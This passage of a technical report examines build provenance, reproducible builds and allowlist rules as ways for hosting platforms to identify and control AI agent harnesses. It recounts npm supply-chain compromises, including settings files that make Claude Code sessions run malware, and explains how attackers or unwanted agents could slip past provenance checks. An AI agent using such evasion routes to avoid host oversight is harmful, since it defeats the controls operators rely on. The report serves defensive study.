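A host could also have compared the malicious version's provenance with that of earlier versions. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that the flaw affected only permissions that had never produced a release, because npm starts using the permanent ID after the first one. The malicious version would therefore have been the first from that repository, and any earlier versions would have had provenance from a different repository or none.

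Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and on 2 October GitHub, which owns npm, announced the 48-hour limit on unused permissions. The limit gives a stranger much less time to use an abandoned name. Zorz points out that GitHub did not say in its statement whether permissions already used to publish before the change also became tied to a permanent ID.

The expiry rule also applies only to npm. Cloud providers that accept GitHub's identity tokens can have the same problem. GitHub (2026) announced in April that it was adding permanent IDs to the part of the token that these providers usually check. The new format is the default for repositories created after 18 June 2026. A host should likewise store the permanent ID in its own rules, where the evidence includes it, and treat the name as a label for human readers.

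### What a stricter rule would have caught

The table shows how the three cases fare under some stricter checks. "Could pass" means an attacker in the same position could probably have satisfied the check.

| What the host requires | TanStack | Red Hat | npm naming flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid record, expected repository name and workflow | Passes | Passes | Passes if the host still expects the old name |
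| Expected release branch or tag | Passes | Refused | Could pass |
| Successful workflow run | Refused once the run has ended | Could pass | Could pass |
| L3 builder | Refused | Could pass | Could pass |
| Record of source review | Could pass | Refused | Could pass |
| Permanent repository ID | Passes | Passes | Refused |

No single check covers every case. The L3 row reflects that isolation protects a build from interference but doesn't stop someone who controls an authorised account from using an isolated builder to build malicious code. This may be surprising, since an L3 rule would have refused the Red Hat packages, which had only npm's L2 provenance. Someone who takes over an old repository name can also use an isolated builder this way, and can name the branches and arrange the reviews there.

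A waiting period before installing new releases can protect a host from kinds of attack it didn't anticipate. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. A host that waited that long would have avoided both the malicious TanStack and Red Hat packages, because researchers identified them on the day they appeared. Waiting also delays useful updates, and it works only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime.

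GitHub's summer changes did not end this type of attack. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that in September 2026 the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another compromised npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance.

### Trusting a pipeline, and everything that enters it

When a host puts a vendor's release process on its allowlist, it admits whatever that process produces, including files that don't exist yet. The allowlist's security therefore depends on every pipeline on it. If a container platform trusted 100 pipelines, and each had an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 63%. The 1% is illustrative, and real pipelines aren't independent. They share GitHub's infrastructure and many of the same packages, so one attack can reach several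 of them.

A list of approved digests would exclude new malicious versions of a package until someone added them, so a host that approved each release separately would have had a chance to notice the problem. The host would lose that advantage if its staff added new digests as soon as valid provenance appeared.

A harness's build level doesn't cover the packages inside it, so a harness can also bring in code from pipelines that the host has never considered. After the TanStack attack, Socket found compromised releases of guardrails-ai and of mistralai, a Python package from the AI company Mistral. If a harness vendor had included one of these releases in an otherwise normal build, the vendor's L3 builder would have packaged the malware and issued an accurate record for the result.

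OpenAI came close to a failure of this type. In March 2026, an attacker tricked the maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, into installing malware, took over the maintainer's logged-in browser session and published a malicious version. An automated OpenAI workflow that helped sign the company's Mac applications downloaded that version. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to replace the signing certificates for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and the Atlas browser, and set a date after which older versions of the applications would stop working. OpenAI traced the problem to a workflow that accepted a movable version label instead of an exact commit and had no waiting period for new packages. The incident does not show that any Codex release contained malware, but a host that recognised Codex by its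 Mac signature would have had to update its rule because of an attack on a package that OpenAI did not write.

The newsletter, written by a JavaScript maintainer whom the same attackers had approached, argues that provenance makes matters worse in such cases by making a malicious package look trustworthy. That seems too strong, because the danger lies in accepting a valid record without checking what it contains. Axios is not an example, since the newsletter is describing what would have happened if the project had used trusted publishing. In the Red Hat case, provenance preserved the best evidence of what had gone wrong.

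An attacker may not need to change the harness or its packages. During the Red Hat incident, the attacker also added settings files to ordinary working branches, so that opening the project in VS Code or starting a Claude Code session there would run the malware. An official, unaltered copy of Claude Code could have started the malware. Removing the malicious packages from npm did not remove the settings files from those branches.

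Agents also keep adding software after a host has admitted them. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting those packages' dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, adds that Bloom blocked a customer's agent as it tried to install one of the packages exposed by the naming flaw. Bloom has a commercial interest in these figures, and an exposed package is not necessarily malicious. Still, a host that checks a harness only on arrival does not check the provenance of anything the agent installs later.

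## Rebuilding software to confirm what it is

A host that relies on a build record has to trust the build system that produced it. An *independent rebuilder*, a person or organisation outside the vendor's release process, can check that system's work by building the software again from its public source and comparing the result with the published file.

Suppose a university acts as a rebuilder for Heron, the invented harness from Example Labs, by building version 2.4.0 from source on its own machines and computing the digest. If the digest matches that of the official release, the host can rule out tampering that affected only Example Labs' build. It doesn't have to trust Example Labs' release workflow or GitHub's build machines to conclude this, but it does have to trust the university or repeat the build itself.

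SLSA points out that an attack on one build system, such as the poisoned cache in the TanStack compromise, doesn't spread to a rebuilder with separate machines. But if both builds download the same infected package, the results will match and both will contain the malware.

### Getting the same file twice

Comparing digests works only if the build is reproducible, and many builds aren't. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk on his work for Debian, Levsen (2026) lists timestamps and the names of build folders as the most common causes of differences between builds. Developers can often keep timestamps from differing by giving the build a fixed time, such as that of the source commit.

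One of the four customers on the hypothetical container platform compiled Heron's unmodified source at home, and the platform found no record for the resulting file. If Example Labs made Heron reproducible, compiling that source with the same tools and instructions would produce a file with the official digest, so the official build record would apply to it. The platform couldn't tell who had compiled the file, but it wouldn't need to. A list of official digests would therefore also cover unmodified private copies, although reproducibility would make the harness easier for anyone to copy exactly.

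### What the rebuilder needs to know

The university can repeat the build only if it knows how Example Labs did it. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two properties. A build is *reproducible* if it gives the same file whenever someone repeats it with the right source, tools and instructions. A published file is *verifiable* if an outsider who starts with only that file can also find out what those were. Heron's build could give identical results every time inside Example Labs, but outsiders still couldn't verify the published file because they don't know which compiler version the company used.

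Debian has less trouble with this because it builds packages on its own machines and keeps a file describing the environment of each build. The service Levsen presents uses these files to rebuild every package Debian distributes and compares each result with the original bit for bit. In May 2026, it could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in forky, the Debian release now in development, and 98.3% of those that work on any type of processor. Reproducible Builds, the project behind much of this work, also runs a harder test that varies the build conditions. It reported that 95.4% of forky's packages were reproducible in this test on the same type of PC.

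Debian now enforces reproducibility as well as measuring it. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that "testing", the collection that becomes the next release, no longer accepts new packages that can't be reproduced or updated packages that have stopped being reproducible. Gevers added in a follow-up message that maintainers can ask for an exception. Older packages that never reproduced can stay for now. For security updates to the current stable release, Levsen's figure for 64-bit PCs was only 82.7%, although this came from a small number of packages.

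Nix, a package manager with a very large software collection, describes each package in a *recipe* that fixes its inputs. The recipe includes a digest of the source code, and the build runs in an isolated environment that blocks any tool the recipe doesn't declare. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the collection taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% still built. Depending on the snapshot, between 69% and 91% matched the original bit for bit, and the share tended to rise over time. Embedded dates caused about 15% of the mismatches. Later slides by Malka and Engelen give the range for these snapshots as 86% to 93%.

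Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) have since extended the experiment to 1.32 million builds in *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, and could again rebuild nearly all of them. In August 2026, the NixOS dashboard listed 96.6% of the components behind the NixOS operating system's minimal installer, a smaller and more closely watched set, as reproducible.

A matching rebuild in Nix doesn't always start from human-readable source code. Engelen (2025) rebuilt the NixOS minimal installer almost entirely from source, but notes in *Reproducing the NixOS Minimal ISO* that for a few packages, including the Go programming language, the "source" is a prebuilt program from the original developers. For those packages, the rebuild confirms that Nix used that program, but not how its developers made it.

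A host that relies on one rebuilder has also moved its trust to a single new party. Levsen asks his audience whether they want to put all their trust in him, and encourages others to run the same service. Five or six such services exist for Debian. A host could accept a file only if several of them agree, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of those. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system that collects rebuild results for Nix. Each participant signs a statement that links the digest of a recipe to the digest of its output, and a central server gathers the statements for comparison. The system had received more than 150,000 reports when the paper was written.

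### Why npm and PyPI are harder

Harness developers often publish through npm or PyPI, which accept finished files and don't control how anyone builds them. Cannon (2026) explains in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python package files lack information needed to rebuild them. They don't record where their source code came from. A *wheel*, the ready-to-install format, can list the tools that built it, but build tools don't routinely fill in that list. Source packages have no place for one.

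Packages that contain only readable Python code need this information too, because a compromised build tool could insert malicious code as it assembles the package. Cannon wants build tools to automatically record the source and software they used, so developers would have no extra work. Trusted organisations could then tell PyPI when they had reproduced a file, and PyPI could display their names beside it. He wants this to be a bonus for packages that can be reproduced, with no penalty for the rest.

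Solarin and colleagues measured how far an outsider can get with the information available now. They took the newest version, as of May 2026, of 34,005 packages on npm, PyPI, Crates.io (the registry for the Rust language) and RubyGems (for Ruby). About 16,000 of these had provenance or a similar publishing record. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages have such records, depending on the registry, so the researchers deliberately included more packages with them than a random sample would.

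The AVP tool first looks for the exact source commit, which it can take from the package's provenance if there is any. Otherwise it looks for a tag with the package's version number, then for a commit that mentions the version around the upload date, and finally uses the last commit before the upload. It works out the build tools from files in the package and the repository. Then it builds the package with the registry's standard commands instead of the project's own release workflow. This avoids repeating any step that an attacker has planted in the workflow, but it fails when a project depends on unusual build steps.

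AVP counts a package as verified if the rebuilt file matches at any of three levels. Solarin and colleagues number them L1 to L3, but they have nothing to do with the SLSA build levels, and L1 is the strictest:

- At L1, the two files are identical, byte for byte, and have the same digest.
- At L2, the packages contain identical files, but details of the archive around them differ, such as timestamps or file order.
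- At L3, some of the contents differ, but only in items from a fixed list of things that don't run, such as documentation and package metadata.

The researchers compiled the L3 list by hand, using their judgement, and accept that it may be too strict or too lenient. They therefore don't treat an L3 match as proof that the differences are harmless.

### How many packages pass from start to finish

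The study's *completion rate* is the share of packages for which AVP found the source, finished the build and had something to compare. Its *match rate* is the share of completed rebuilds that matched at any level. A host with an arbitrary package needs both steps to succeed, so the useful figure is the product of the two rates.

Take the 4,500 npm packages without provenance. AVP completed 50.9% of them, or about 2,290. Of these, 52.9% matched, or about 1,210. That is 27% of the packages it started with. The same multiplication for the other registries gives these results:

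| Packages without provenance | Completed | Matched, of those completed | Verified from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |

Even these figures make the registries look better than they are in one respect, because the researchers left out packages with no link to a public source repository. Depending on the registry, between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages have no valid link. However, a better tool could verify more of the packages that AVP tried.

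Crates.io does well partly because its packages consist of source code in a standard wrapper that includes information about the commit. People who install a Rust program usually run a compiled version, which a match on the source package doesn't cover. Compiled code is generally harder to reproduce. On PyPI, packages with compiled parts matched far less often than those in pure Python, because the output depends on the compiler, its settings and the type of machine. The choice of build tool, which a harness vendor can change, mattered most, while a package's size and popularity made little difference.

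### Why so many rebuilds don't match

A mismatch that looks like tampering to a host can have an ordinary explanation. Solarin and colleagues found such explanations when they examined 134 packages that had provenance but didn't match byte for byte. A coding agent did much of the work, testing each explanation by correcting the suspected cause and checking whether the match improved. They identified 185 causes, since a package could have several.

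The most common cause of a mismatch, with 47 cases, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. For example, one Python package was built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that translates Python into C, while the rebuild used 3.2.6 and generated different C files. In another 38 cases, the release workflow had changed the source before building, for example by inserting the version number. In 28 cases, the workflow had generated files that the standard build commands don't produce. These three causes made up 61% of the total.

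In a test of 210 packages, half from npm and half from Crates.io, rerunning each project's original workflow improved the result for only five. Most of the workflows failed to run outside GitHub. In the one case where a mismatch became an exact match, the workflow happened to specify the right version of a build tool.

The strictest comparison also raises many false alarms. Dietrich and White (*No Snake Oil*, 2026) ran two rebuilding tools on 10,449 releases of popular pure-Python packages. One of the tools, Google's OSS Rebuild, rebuilt 56.5% of the releases it attempted, but only 19.1% of those rebuilds, or about 11% of all attempts, had the same digest as the published file. A Python wheel contains a list of digests of its own files, so a trivial change to one file also changes the list. Dietrich and White warn that engineers who receive an alert for every mismatch will soon ignore all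 the alerts, including those for real attacks.

They wrote a comparison tool that ignores differences such as line endings or the version of a well-known build tool. With it, OSS Rebuild confirmed a match for about 42% of all the releases. The tool's rules are meant never to hide a change in behaviour, but people checked this by reading the rules rather than by formal proof.

An approximate match is less useful to a host than an identical digest. The host can use it to confirm that the official Heron file corresponds to the public source, and then add the official digest to its list. But a copy that a customer built would still have a different digest. To recognise that copy, the host would have to run the comparison tool on it, which requires access to the file and some idea of which harness to compare it with.

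### Why provenance helps less than it seems to

Provenance identifies the source commit, and failure to find the commit was the main reason rebuilds didn't complete. Packages with provenance are verified much more often. On npm, AVP completed rebuilds for 72.4% of them, and 73.2% of those rebuilds matched, so it verified 53% overall, compared with 27% of packages without provenance.

Using the provenance records accounts for only 1.5 points of that 26-point difference on npm. Solarin and colleagues processed the packages with provenance a second time, making AVP ignore the records and search for the source as it does for any other package. The npm packages with provenance still did 24.5 points better than those without it. Using the records added 0.8 points on Crates.io and 3.6 on PyPI, the largest gain of the four registries, but made the result 0.9 points worse on RubyGems.

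The researchers conclude that projects adopting provenance also tend to have tidier build and release practices. Their commits are probably easy to find without provenance, and a correct commit doesn't supply the missing tool versions. The provenance record can also identify the wrong commit. Dietrich and White describe a release of freezegun, a Python testing package, whose provenance identified the commit that started the release workflow. A later commit changed the version number to 1.5.2, so rebuilding from the recorded commit produced version 1.5.1.

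A host can't expect a package to become independently verifiable just because its vendor has turned on provenance. The vendor would also have to record the exact build tools and any changes the workflow made to the source. Provenance is still as useful as before for the checks it was designed for in SLSA.

### Rebuilding as a public service

Google's OSS Rebuild rebuilds published packages so that hosts don't have to. Suozzo (2025) explains in *Introducing OSS Rebuild* that the service works out how to build a package, builds it, and compares the result with the published file after removing harmless differences. If they match, it publishes signed SLSA provenance that includes the build instructions. The original developers don't have to do anything, and the service can cover old releases that never had provenance. If the published package contains code that isn't in the public source, the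 service won't issue provenance for it. Where the automation fails, people can write the build instructions by hand, and Suozzo reports early success in using language models to work them out from a project's documentation.

Coverage is the main limitation. According to Google's *OSS Rebuild* project page, the service rebuilds only the most popular packages in each registry. Solarin and colleagues compared it with AVP on 600 widely used packages, half of which OSS Rebuild already supported. AVP verified 331 and OSS Rebuild 158:

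| Registry (200 packages each) | AVP | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 160 | 27 |
| npm | 82 | 80 |
| PyPI | 89 | 51 |
| Total | 331 | 158 |

Crates.io accounts for 133 packages of AVP's 173-package lead. On npm, where many harnesses are available, the two tools verified almost the same number of packages, and OSS Rebuild did better on the packages it supported because its instructions handled JavaScript that developers had heavily transformed before publishing. The researchers ran one version of OSS Rebuild themselves and may have missed settings that would have improved its results. The two tools verified partly different packages, so a host that accepted a match from either would have covered 369 of the 600, or about 62%.

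### Using rebuilds to identify agents

Reproducible builds are most useful to a host that can see its customers' files and wants to find well-known open-source harnesses. A container platform could list the digests of every official release and search its customers' images for them. For a reproducible harness, this would find unmodified copies whether the customer had downloaded or compiled them. A match covers only the published code, so Heron would still match for the customer who instructed it to scan other companies' servers. A rebuild also reproduces any malicious code in the public source. Levsen similarly notes that insecure software remains insecure when someone builds it reproducibly.

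Somebody also has to keep the list current by confirming the digest of each new release. If Example Labs released a version every week for three operating systems, the host would need 156 new entries a year. Rebuilding takes little computing time. Dietrich and White's experiment ran for about 24 days on a single computer, or less than two minutes per attempted rebuild. Finding out why a rebuild failed is harder, and until someone does, the host must either refuse an update that may fix a security flaw or accept it unconfirmed.

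Modified harnesses are harder to identify because they match no official digest. If the person who changed Heron publishes the new source, a rebuilder can link the file to it, but the host still has to find that source and recognise it as a harness. If the changes stay private, or the harness is closed-source, there is nothing public to compare the file with. The vendor of a closed-source harness could let an auditor rebuild it in confidence, but the host would then have to trust the auditor.

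Most other software on a rented server, such as a company's own accounting scripts, has no public source either. A host that finds no match for a file therefore can't tell a disguised agent from a customer's private program.

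## What happens when a host enforces a provenance rule

A host that admits only software with provenance will turn away many harmless programs, because most packages don't have it. Whether the rule is still worthwhile depends on how often it blocks harmful software and how much control the host has over what people run.

### How much software has provenance

Published adoption figures run from 2% to more than 50%. They don't conflict, because they count different things.

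The lowest figures cover whole registries. The rebuild study by Solarin and colleagues, for example, found 2.0% to 6.6%, looking only at each package's newest version. A package that hasn't had a release since its registry introduced provenance can't have any, however careful its developer. *Attestations*, by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build PyPI's system, reports that in late 2024 only 5% of the 360 most-downloaded Python packages had attestations. About two-thirds of those packages had not had a release since attestations became available.

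The figure is much higher among active packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that 43% of the npm packages in three samples had provenance on at least one release. Every package in those samples had at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. Only 13.7% of the candidates drawn at random from the registries for one sample had released that often. In two of these samples pooled with a fourth, 51.4% of popular npm packages had provenance, compared with 25.9% of randomly chosen ones.

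PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing and that more than 20% of the files uploaded that year were published that way. It also reports that 17% of uploads included an attestation. Both percentages count uploads, so a project that releases every week adds far more to them than one that releases every other year.

Suppose a registry has 1,000 packages, of which 100 still get regular releases, and 40 of those have provenance. Then 4% of all its packages and 40% of its active ones have provenance. A host would need a third figure, the share of programs running on its machines that have provenance, which none of these studies measured. That share would be higher if customers mostly installed popular, current packages, and lower if they ran their own private scripts.

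### Who checks the records

Provenance protects a host only if someone checks it. PyPI checks attestations on upload and rejects any whose signature it can't verify (PyPI, 2024), but it still accepts files with no attestation. Python's *PEP 740*, the standard behind the system, makes no recommendation on whether attestations should be mandatory or whether installers should check them.

Most well-known installers don't check provenance by default, though nobody seems to have counted how many do. npm requires a separate command for the check. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has a provenance-based rule that is off by default. Homebrew, a package manager for Mac and Linux, can verify who built its packages if users change a setting. Its maintainers hope to make this the default once they can write the check entirely in Ruby, the language Homebrew uses. In late 2024, pip and uv,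 the main Python installers, had no standard way to do the check. In the forum thread *Ideas for client side package provenance checks*, a developer working on uv blamed the lack of a stable Sigstore library in Rust.

An exception is aube, another installer for npm packages, where aube's default setting is a rule like pnpm's.

Installers have been adopting other defences much faster. *Package manager trends* (2026), a September round-up of sixteen weeks of changes, found that more tools had added waiting periods for new releases than any other feature. It also describes new malware checks and limits on scripts that run during installation, but doesn't list provenance checks among the trends. npm 12 now blocks dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them, as GitHub had announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). These defences have an advantage as defaults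 because they work on every package, including the majority without provenance.

Container platforms may be somewhat further along. In a Red Hat survey, roughly half of organisations had adopted signing and verification for container images. But a signature alone doesn't show how the image was built, so fewer organisations may be checking provenance.

### A provenance rule tested on npm

The most detailed measurements of an enforced rule come from an optional setting that pnpm introduced in November 2025 as `no-downgrade`. The setting ranks a trusted publisher above provenance and provenance above no evidence, and it refuses a version that ranks below the strongest earlier version of the same package. It therefore doesn't require every package to have provenance. The rule is meant to catch a thief who uses a stolen npm token to publish a malicious version outside the project's usual workflow,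 since that version would lack the evidence the workflow normally leaves.

Santos-Grueiro measured how much this rule disrupts ordinary use. On 27 September 2026, he had pnpm 10.29.3 work out how to install the latest version of each of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and 997 others drawn at random from the 10,000 most recently updated. With the rule on, pnpm could not install 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) or 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). All but one of these 92 worked with the rule off. In a second random draw a week later, 9.2% failed.

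A single refused release can stop many installations, because pnpm also checks the packages that a package depends on. Version 6.3.1 of semver, a tool that compares version numbers and is downloaded about a billion times a week, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In June 2023, semver's developers fixed a security flaw in version 7.5.2 and published it with provenance. The next month, a maintainer applied the fix to the older 6.x series and published 6.3.1 by hand, without provenance. pnpm orders releases by date, so it compares 6.3.1 with the earlier 7.x releases and refuses the security fix as a "possible package takeover".

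One user asked pnpm to compare releases only within the same major version. This would have let the semver fix through and removed up to 59 of the 92 failures, but it would also have admitted some attacks. When an attacker took over the Axios maintainer's account in March 2026, one of the malicious releases was 0.30.4, on an older series. The narrower rule would have accepted it because the maintainers' own previous release on that series, 0.30.3, also had no provenance and listed the same account.

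Santos-Grueiro reviewed npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 to find out what the rule could catch. Of 1,654 attacked packages, 289 (17.5%) had published provenance or used a trusted publisher before the attack. The rule could not have flagged attacks on the others, because they had no earlier evidence to compare a new release with. Two campaigns account for about half of the 289, so the percentage is uncertain (95% interval 6.5% to 43.9%). Attackers also published 119 malicious versions through projects' own trusted publishers, as in the TanStack attack, and the rule would have flagged none of them.

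He also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases in total. The rule flagged 17 of the 41, assuming the releases carried no evidence. The attackers had enough access to add evidence to 15 of those 17, which would have got them past the rule. pnpm checks whether evidence is present but not whether it comes from the project's own repository. A rule like the one for Heron is stricter because it names the expected repository.

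A strict one-day delay on new releases would have worked better than the rule. Half of the malicious releases were online for about three hours or less, so the delay would have kept out 36 of the 41, including 12 of the 17 that the rule flagged. A seven-day delay would have kept out 40. The rule adds protection to a delay only when a malicious release stays up longer than the delay and has weaker evidence than an earlier version.

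### Exceptions and false alarms

Many people who turn the rule on soon make exceptions to it. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that use it, and 37.1% of them exempt at least one release. Of those with exemptions, 994 exempt semver 6.3.1. Exempting one reviewed version does little harm, but 290 repositories exempt whole packages, so any later malicious version of those packages would also get through.

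aube comes with 12 packages already exempted, including semver. aube's *Trust policy downgrades* gives several innocent reasons for a failure, such as a maintainer publishing by hand or a company's copy of the registry dropping the evidence. It advises users to look for a version that still has the evidence before they exempt anything, and warns that an exemption isn't proof that a package is safe.

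A host could check the full identity of the workflow that signed each release, including the branch or tag, which would have exposed the strange branch in the Red Hat attack. But when Santos-Grueiro simulated a rule that raises an alert whenever this identity changes, it flagged 125 of the 165 packages with at least two signed releases (75.8%). Many projects sign each release from a tag containing its version number, so the identity changes every time. Ignoring branches and tags reduced the share to 13.9%, but discarded the information that mattered in the Red Hat case. Accepting any tag but still comparing branches flagged 30.3%. That seems a sensible compromise for a host with staff to investigate the alerts, though an attacker who can publish from a tag would not trigger one.

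All these rules rely on a package's history, so they do little for packages that never had provenance. A host that required provenance from every package would refuse those too. Of the 249 npm packages across Santos-Grueiro's four samples, all with fairly regular releases, 145 had never published a release with evidence.

### Missing provenance as a warning sign

A host might accept programs without provenance but treat them as suspicious. Whether this makes sense depends on how common provenance is among ordinary programs.

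Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 programs on a platform is an unwanted agent runtime, and that no unwanted runtime has provenance. The second assumption favors the rule, since someone can misuse an official copy of Heron. Suppose also that 6.6% of ordinary programs have provenance, the highest of the registry figures. Out of 100,000 programs, all 100 unwanted ones lack provenance, but so do about 93,300 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. A program without provenance therefore has a 1.07 in 1,000 chance of being unwanted, hardly more than the 1 in 1,000 chance for any program on the platform.

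In general, if a share *p* of ordinary programs has provenance and no unwanted ones do, then missing provenance multiplies the odds that a program is unwanted by 1/(1 − *p*). The table applies this to several values of *p*:

| Ordinary programs with provenance | Odds of "unwanted" multiplied by | Unwanted per 1,000 programs without provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 6.6% | 1.07 | 1.07 |
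| 43% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 99% | 100 | 91 |

These numbers are illustrative. The first three percentages are shares of packages in registries, not of programs running on a host's machines, and a package may run on millions of machines or on none. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, but the multiplier doesn't depend on it. At current registry-wide adoption, the multiplier is close to 1 even under assumptions that favour the rule. If unwanted runtimes had provenance as often as ordinary software does, missing provenance would not be evidence that a program is unwanted.

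The last row shows that a missing record becomes informative when nearly everything on a platform has provenance, although in this example 10 of every 11 programs without provenance would still be harmless. A host can reach 99% only if it can require its users to build software in a particular way.

### Log, restrict or refuse

Google enforces a provenance rule on Borg, its internal system for running containers. *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how this worked as of May 2024. Each service has a policy that specifies which code may run under its identity. By default, the code must come from Google's source repository and be built by Google's build system with signed provenance. At least one other engineer normally has to approve each change to the repository. When someone submits a job, Borg checks it against the policy and issues its credentials only if it passes.

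Google's policy also covers configuration, so employees have to submit command-line settings for the same review as code. On a cluster with Google's default policy, the customer who told Heron to scan other companies' servers would have needed a colleague's approval if those instructions were in the submitted configuration. The review would not cover instructions that an agent receives while running.

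A host with less control can record unlisted software, limit what it can do, or refuse to run it.

Logging breaks nothing, so a host can use it to find out what a stricter rule would block. But somebody has to read the log, and on an open platform where most software lacks provenance, nearly every program would be in it. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that even at Google, starting with logging alone left the operations team spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rule from the start for new projects, after a brief trial to check that the policy is correct. Lees and Chuvakin still recommend that organisations new to this start with a trial, then require provenance from their own build system before adding further checks.

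A host that restricts unlisted software lets it run, but with less access. Google does a version of this by requiring its strict policy for services that can reach user data or other sensitive information, and allowing looser rules for test and development jobs that can't. A container platform could run an unlisted image but withhold certain credentials or limit its outgoing connections. Limiting connections would hamper many agents without the platform having to identify them, because a harness usually needs to reach a remote model. An agent that uses a model on the same machine would be less affected. The limits would also hamper a customer's online shop that needs to contact a payment company, so the platform would have to handle requests for exceptions.

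Refusing software gives the strongest protection and causes the most disruption. Google lets staff override a refusal in an emergency, for example when a service is down and the fix hasn't been through the normal build process. Staff must give a reason, and Google logs the job and alerts its security team and the team that owns the service. A host that refuses software without a similar override will sooner or later block an urgent repair, as pnpm does with the semver fix. Google also rechecks jobs at least once a day, because a policy may have changed since a job started.

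### Where an allowlist is realistic

A company's own cluster is the best place for an allowlist because the company decides how its staff build software, can find out who owns each program, and can order a team to fix a missing record. The allowlist would also stop an employee from deploying an unapproved harness, even if nobody at the company had heard of it. Google says adoption was easier because most of its teams already used one source control system, one review process and one build system. According to Lees and Chuvakin, enforcing the rules across teams with different tools is a "huge challenge". Google also makes exceptions for some machine-learning development, which it says doesn't suit human review before deployment, and uses other controls there. Changes that outside developers make to open-source code often don't get Google's usual level of review.

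A platform that runs containers for paying customers has less authority. It could offer an optional allowlist that lets each customer choose which builders and repositories to accept for their own containers. This would protect customers from intruders who try to deploy something else, but it wouldn't stop a customer from approving an unwanted agent.

A provenance rule is hardest to enforce on open server rental, because the customer controls the machine and can install anything after it starts. The provider doesn't normally read the customer's files, and even if it did, it would have no list of what each customer's private software should look like. A provider that refused all software without provenance would lose most of its ordinary customers, and someone running an unwanted agent could move to a less strict provider or build the agent's harness so that it has a valid provenance record.

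### Small developers, privacy and dependence on GitHub

Allowlists based on provenance favour developers who release through a large build service. Someone who publishes a small tool from a laptop may fail the check even if the software is good.

Registries have tried to make compliance easy. PyPI, for example, produces attestations by default for trusted publishing from GitHub. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, GitHub said developers could still publish to npm from their own computers if they used two-factor login. But those releases have no provenance, so a host that requires it would refuse them.

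Building software centrally is better for small developers because they don't need to produce any provenance. Homebrew's maintainers review the build recipe for each package in its main collection, then compile the package from source on Homebrew's build machines. In 2026, when an attacker compromised releases of Trivy, a security scanner, Homebrew's version was unaffected because Homebrew had built it from source. But reviewing and building every package takes work, and Homebrew can't do it for closed-source applications, which it distributes as the vendor supplies them.

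Complying may take little work for projects that already have an automated release process. In April 2026, uuid's maintainers manually published a security fix for an older release series of the widely used npm package, and pnpm's rule blocked it. Five days later they released the fix again through the project's trusted publisher, and pnpm accepts that version.

Provenance also raises a privacy concern because it publicly links a release to a repository and workflow, and developers can't remove the entry from Sigstore's log. Trail of Bits explains that PyPI doesn't publish the credential a workflow uses to identify itself, partly because it might reveal personal information. The public certificate contains only selected details, which identify a workflow but don't directly identify a person. A developer can therefore have provenance without giving a legal name, although the account behind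 the repository may still reveal who they are.

npm shows a warning when the source behind a provenance record is private or no longer exists, according to its *Viewing package provenance*. A verification summary, like those Kubernetes publishes for its images, would suit a company with private source code better.

More personal detail would sometimes help catch attackers. The malicious Axios releases listed the usual account, but the attacker had changed its email address. Santos-Grueiro found that a rule comparing email addresses would have flagged both releases, along with 17 others in 12 packages across his samples. The gain in security would probably not last, however, because an attacker who controls an account can leave its email address unchanged.

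The remaining objection, made in a post on blog.stephane-robert.info, is that trusted publishing "concentrates risk" because it works only with large build platforms, which makes everyone's security depend on them. In Santos-Grueiro's data, nearly all signing identities from automated workflows belonged to GitHub. Homebrew acknowledges that GitHub hosts most of its infrastructure and describes Sigstore's public log as the one cross-check in its package pipeline that GitHub doesn't host.

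Registries are accepting more build services. In 2025, PyPI began to accept GitLab installations that organisations run themselves, and it now lets organisations use their own identity systems. GitHub has promised to support more build services on npm. But snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* points out that a registry doesn't accept every build service because it has to trust each one to handle security properly. Hosts face the same choice. If they accept only a few builders, they depend on GitHub and a few others, but each builder they add gives attackers another place to obtain a record that the host will accept.

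## Checking what is running on a machine

A company that rents out servers can check a program's provenance before a customer gets the machine, but the customer may install different software later. Remote attestation addresses this by checking the machine itself. Its security hardware records software as it loads, then signs a report that someone elsewhere can check.

### From measurement to verdict

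Suppose the container platform from the earlier examples wants to confirm that one of its servers started with approved software. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the roles that the internet's standards body defines for this. The *attester* is the machine being examined, the *verifier* judges its report, and the *relying party* acts on that judgement. The platform could be both verifier and relying party, or it could use an independent verifier.

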